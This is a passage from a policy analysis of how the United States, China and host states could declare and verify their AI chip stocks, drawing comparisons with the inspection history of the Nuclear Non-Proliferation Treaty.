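| 1: months 0–6 | Total to the nearest million, and a sealed site list | A range of 2 to 5 million, and a sealed site list | Short-term licences to rent more compute abroad | The US trades a precise figure for a vague one. China becomes more dependent on rented chips. | Each side opens two sites that satellites have already found, and inspectors confirm the entries |
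| 2: months 6–18 | Updated total, and 20 sites chosen at random | Exact total, and 4 sites chosen at random | Legal status for declared smuggled chips, and longer rental licences | The US may reward a false list. China reveals roughly how much was smuggled. | Neither side has an unexplained mismatch or an unanswered question about a suspected site |
| 3: from month 18 | All sites and their totals, with chip types still sealed | The same | Licences to buy chips over several years | Neither side can take back its site list | Yearly renewal, with talks on limits if both want them |

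The United States receives information at every stage, and in the third stage both governments promise not to attack the listed sites. Washington gives a precise total first because its total is better known than Beijing's. If Beijing stops after the first stage, Washington can let the rental licences expire and will have lost very little. If Washington stops, Beijing will have confirmed only a range.

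China's exposure rises sharply in the second stage, because an exact total would help American analysts estimate its stock of smuggled chips. The legal protection for those chips would therefore have to take effect before China declared the total. By the third stage neither side can undo the exchange, so a government that expects relations to worsen should stop before then.

Random selection matters because a state that chose which sites to open could leave any false entries until last. Philippe and colleagues note that North Korea might prefer to choose the sites itself, starting with the least sensitive. That choice could be acceptable in the first stage, when the main purpose is to test the procedure.

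Opening the same share of sites on each list does not give equal assurance. If a tenth of the entries on each list were false, opening 20 of the 200 American sites would uncover at least one false entry 89% of the time, but opening 4 of China's 40 would do so only 36% of the time. China would have to open 16 sites, or 40% of its list, to offer about the same assurance. Beijing would see that as a much heavier duty, while Washington would see it as the same standard. In this schedule, Washington accepts the weaker check in the second stage, when most of what it has given is still temporary.

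Even temporary access to rented chips could be valuable. According to IFP, the White House claims that Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model, was trained on advanced Nvidia chips rented in Thailand. IFP considers such access a gap in export controls and wants Washington to close it. It also wants to increase the American advantage in compute to well over 100 to 1, partly to give Washington more leverage in negotiations. If Washington tightened its controls that far during the second stage, Beijing would probably conclude that the promised licences were worth less than the access it was losing elsewhere.

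IFP suggests a more modest step for the existing American-Chinese dialogue, in which the two governments would discuss which verification technologies they would use and in what circumstances. They could do that before the first stage without exchanging any figures.

### When the stock outgrows the schedule

If both stocks grow 2.5-fold a year, the American total rises from 40 million to about 158 million by month 18 and the Chinese total rises from 4 million to about 16 million, which keeps the ratio at 10 to 1. But if China's stock grows only 1.5-fold a year, perhaps because of memory shortages, it reaches about 7 million and the ratio widens to more than 21 to 1, so neither government could safely project later stocks from the first-stage figures.

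The original seals would become just as outdated. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, the sealed list would cover only about a quarter of the hardware by the start of the third stage, even if every entry were true. The rest would have arrived after the first seal.

As a partial remedy, Philippe and colleagues propose that a state sign a new seal at regular intervals and include a hash of the previous one. The chain of seals commits the state to its whole history of declarations. The latest list would miss at most about a fifth of the stock with quarterly seals, and about 7% with monthly ones. Publishing a string of characters every month takes almost no effort, but collecting the figures behind it could be hard. IFP recommends that the Commerce Department build a registry of American chips from the makers' sales records, which would make frequent American updates easier.

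Frequent seals would create a new risk. If a state opened the whole series for one site, its rival could see how quickly chips had arrived and estimate how many the factories were producing. The state could open only the newest entry, but it would then lose much of the benefit of a checkable history. Inspection results would also go out of date quickly, since a hall might hold twice as many chips in December as inspectors had counted in March.

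Shorter stages would keep the figures more current but leave less time to pass reporting laws and settle disputes. The ozone treaty could allow ten years because factories and refrigerators change slowly. The draft by Scher and colleagues schedules a review conference every three years. In that time, an unrestricted stock of compute growing at the recent pace would increase almost sixteenfold. They acknowledge that the interval may need to be shorter.

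The governments could keep the 18-month timetable but have the rental licences expire every three months unless China supplied a new seal and an updated total. China would then soon lose the extra compute if it stopped reporting, and Washington would soon stop receiving current figures if it stopped issuing licences.

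## What would states with little compute gain from joining?

A state with few chips would gain almost nothing from declaring its own stock. It would join for what others offered in return, such as chips, a say in the rules or access to the large holders' figures. Some of these states host data centres full of other countries' chips, so the United States and China might need them more than the states' own holdings suggest.

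### Allies, hosts and everyone else

Many rich American allies have little AI compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share of the world total at under 5% in 2025. The major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe appear to have less combined computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no publicly known large cluster in operation, though they presumably have smaller ones.

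The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is becoming a host on a much larger scale. ServerNews reported that in November 2025 Washington allowed leading Emirati and Saudi companies to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so each company could buy the equivalent of nearly 90,000 H100s. The first chips reached the UAE in May 2026, and its ambassador in Washington said the first 200 megawatts of the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would open "very soon", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official as first AI chips delivered* (2026).

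A site in Texas with slightly more power than that runs about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, or 250,000 H100-equivalents. If the Abu Dhabi campus used similar chips throughout, it would eventually hold about six million H100-equivalents, more than the Institute for Progress's October estimate for all of China. China's stock will have grown by the time the campus is complete, but one host country could still have as much compute on its territory as a major power.

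Public totals of AI compute are hard to find for Southeast Asian hosts such as Malaysia and Thailand. Most other states have almost no AI compute, so their declarations might list one university cluster or nothing at all.

### Who declares a data centre in the Gulf?

Suppose an American cloud company keeps 100,000 H100-equivalents in Abu Dhabi and rents all of them to an Indian company. As with ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia, three governments could each claim the chips, and the total depends on which rule each applies.

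| How the governments count | UAE declares | United States declares | India declares | Total declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE by location, US by owner, India by user | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| UAE and India by owner, US by location | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All by location | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| All by location, but the UAE has not joined | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All by owner | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

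Counting all chips by one rule, either location or owner, prevents double counting. Counting by location works only if the host country has joined. Counting by owner would let the United States declare American-owned chips in the UAE even if the UAE hadn't joined. Epoch AI's ownership data, for example, leaves out the host country. But anyone checking the American declaration would have to enter a building in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE could refuse them entry.

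Chips can also change ownership without moving. The Emirati companies G42 and Core42 can buy advanced American chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026). If they haven't become American companies by then, they will have to apply to the Commerce Department, whose rule doesn't explain what becoming American involves. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become American, with mostly American investors, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Under an ownership rule, that change would immediately shift its chips from the Emirati declaration to the American one.

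The reverse problem exists in New York state, where Core42 is expanding a site from 18 to 60 megawatts. The chips there are in the United States but, for now, have an Emirati owner.

Governments could avoid most of this by giving each site a common reference number and listing its location, owner and main users in separate columns. Anyone could then add up one column without counting a chip twice. The users column would again be the hardest to fill.

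### Reasons to declare

Chips are the obvious benefit to offer, but some hosts can get them in other ways. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment to the UAE* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that when Washington loosened its export controls on the UAE in July 2026, the official notice cited the country's help against Iran and its investments in the United States. The earlier approval, in November 2025, had depended on security guarantees, and Khaleej Times describes the safeguards as under joint oversight with Washington.

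The UAE therefore probably gives the American government a lot of information about its chips already. An international declaration would mainly extend that information to China and other countries, and Washington could hardly offer the UAE chips in return when it already sells them freely. Easier access to chips would matter more to a country that still needs a licence for every large order.

Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty on superintelligence, expect the United States and China to attract other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and to press reluctant ones with sanctions. The draft gives these countries less say, so most would have to accept rules that others could change. The treaty's Executive Council might later admit states with significant power or leverage over AI development. The Netherlands might qualify because the Dutch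 company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

Better information about American and Chinese compute would help a government decide whether to rent American compute or build its own. But if the two countries published their totals, every government could read them without joining. Sharing the figures only with members would create a reason to join, but the two powers would then have to trust many more governments with them. They could limit the risk by sharing national totals with all members and exchanging site lists only with each other.

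Host governments might also learn who uses the compute on their territory. If an agreement required cloud companies to report to the host, Malaysia, for example, could find out how much of the compute there serves Chinese companies.

### Reasons to refuse

A state with almost no chips would get little from joining except paperwork. It might need a reporting law and officials who could tell one chip from another. Later deadlines, like those the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries, would delay this work but not make it more worthwhile.

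Host states would have more to lose from joining. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, attacks hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE. Six months later, Amazon said it could not restore data and resources held only in one of its zones there, according to EnterpriseAM. An official list showing whose chips each site held could help someone choose the next targets, even though the attackers did not need a declaration to find these buildings.

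A host could also lose business by joining. If Malaysia disclosed its data centres' customers and a neighbour did not, companies that valued secrecy could rent from the neighbour. Hosts that compete for the same customers would therefore prefer to join at the same time.

Another fear is that an agreement would fix the present ranking. Governments could later use the declared totals as ceilings, so a state that expected this would do better to buy chips before declaring. Even identical limits could favour the leaders. The ban on large training runs in the draft by Scher and colleagues would apply to everyone, but American and Chinese companies could keep using the advanced models they had already trained, while newcomers could not train any.

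### The offer to open American nuclear plants

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, gave its members unequal legal rights. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them. All other members had to renounce them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament.

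During the 1967 negotiations, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to the one-sided inspections. They feared that inspectors would disrupt their plants and learn their trade secrets while American competitors operated undisturbed, according to the State Department history in the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*. West German opposition, however, really rested on political and military factors, according to a declassified American analysis in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

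On 2 December 1967 President Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". The offer, quoted in Carter's (1978) *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement on Nuclear Safeguards*, covered government and private sites, including the fuel in power reactors and the plants that made and reprocessed it. Britain made a similar offer two days later. The Soviet Union had made no comparable gesture by 1971, according to an American intelligence paper at the National Security Archive.

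The exclusion was broader than it sounded, because the US government alone decided which sites were eligible. The agreement's text, published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed the government to remove a site from the list at any time, in exceptional cases without advance notice, and to move nuclear material from an inspected plant to one closed to inspectors. The inspections therefore could not show that the United States had stopped making weapons. They were designed instead to put American companies under the same burden as their foreign competitors.

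According to the State Department history, the American and British offers were instrumental in winning over the main industrial countries, and West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the offers' importance. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, years before the American agreement took effect in December 1980. A credible promise may have been enough to persuade them, or other pressures may have mattered more.

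The United States then listed more than 200 eligible sites, and the IAEA first chose three for full inspections. The United States and Britain had as many eligible sites as all the non-nuclear states together, so inspecting them all would have doubled the agency's inspection budget. Australia had proposed concentrating on plants that had advanced designs or were commercially sensitive. By the end of 1984 the IAEA had selected every American commercial plant that made fuel for power reactors, some for full inspection and others only for reporting and design checks. This addressed the commercial complaint at a reasonable cost, but it was far from equal treatment.

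At an IAEA meeting in June 2013, a few governments again asked for more inspections in the nuclear powers, according to Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013). Expense was still an obstacle. An American laboratory estimated in 1996 that covering all nuclear material in the eight countries then thought to have nuclear weapons would take 35,000 person-days of inspection a year, compared with 8,200 for the agency's existing work.

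Washington could make a similar offer for compute by opening its commercial data centres to the same checks as those in host countries. That might reassure a Japanese or French cloud company worried about its trade secrets. About three-quarters of known AI compute is in the United States, so equal coverage would mean inspecting roughly three times as much there as in all other countries combined, and inspectors would probably have to check only a sample. The military exclusion would also be harder to define than it was for nuclear plants, because an army can rent chips in a commercial data centre.

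### India's objection to two classes of state

India objected to the treaty's basic structure. On 28 September 1967 its representative, V. C. Trivedi, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that controls should be "universal, objective and non-discriminatory" (*Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting*, 1967). He thought it unjustified to suspect only "the weak, the unarmed and the unpossessed" when powerful states gave more cause for suspicion. India would accept stricter controls than it had proposed as long as they applied to everyone. Trivedi proposed deleting the words "non-nuclear-weapon States" from the article on controls, so that the nuclear powers would have to accept whatever controls they demanded of others.

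Johnson's offer, made two months later, did not satisfy India. In a secret note for the prime minister, *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'*, Husain (1968) called the American and British offers "illusory", because a government could hide anything by calling it part of a weapons programme. But he advised against pressing the point, since it would only embarrass the Soviet Union.

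The note also shows that Indian officials did not fully believe their own public case. Husain described one of India's main arguments, that the treaty should stop the existing powers from building more weapons, as "purely tactical". Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to keep the option of a bomb because of China and Pakistan, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*. India never joined the treaty, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. Equal inspections would have removed one of India's arguments but probably would not have changed its decision.

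Payment might not have worked either. Trivedi had insisted in an earlier session, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *ENDC/PV.308*, that nobody wanted compensation. A compute agreement could face the same problem with any state that hopes to become a large holder, and India may again be one of them. The financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranks India fifth among ten countries as a location for AI data centres, but second if it could build them a year faster.

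A compute agreement could at least avoid dividing states into permanent classes. The NPT classified states by whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before a fixed date, so India, which tested later, could never qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. If a compute agreement required declarations from states with at least a certain number of chips, the duty would apply to any state that reached that number. A ceiling based on current chip stocks would divide states permanently again.

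### Two parties first, or everyone at once?

The NPT began largely as the work of two parties. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted a joint draft on 24 August 1967 that still lacked the article on inspections. Trivedi complained that the superpowers and their allies had negotiated among themselves for about a year, while the non-aligned states had only just seen the result. According to Husain, the two powers accepted four amendments the following January, nearly all on disarmament. The other states got better promises, but the treaty still divided its members into nuclear and non-nuclear states. About 190 states eventually joined, so drafting by two powers did not prevent wide membership, although it gave India a grievance to cite when it stayed out.

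A two-party exchange of compute figures would be quicker, since only two governments would have to agree on a counting rule and trust each other with the results. SALT left out British and French forces for a similar reason. But if the two declared only what was on their territory, they would leave out about 18% of the AI compute supplied since 2022, going by Epoch's trade data. That is almost twice China's share. Either could also put new chips in a country that had not joined.

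Opening the exchange to everyone from the start would close that gap if the hosts took part. It would also give site lists to many more governments and let states with hardly any chips delay an agreement on the rest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues instead propose a coalition of democracies with common standards for transparency and incident reporting. That could bring in allies early, but it would leave out China, whose declaration Washington would most want to see.

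Starting with two parties makes more sense for a declaration than for a halt to AI development. Scher and colleagues warn that if only the United States and China halted, the next closest developer would catch up, probably within a couple of years. A declaration doesn't slow its members down, so it wouldn't give outsiders the same chance to catch up.

The two governments could begin by counting chips by owner, which would cover most of the American hardware in the Gulf without an Emirati declaration. They would need to consult the main hosts before settling the rule, because inspecting those chips later would require the hosts' consent. States with few chips could join afterwards by submitting a national total.
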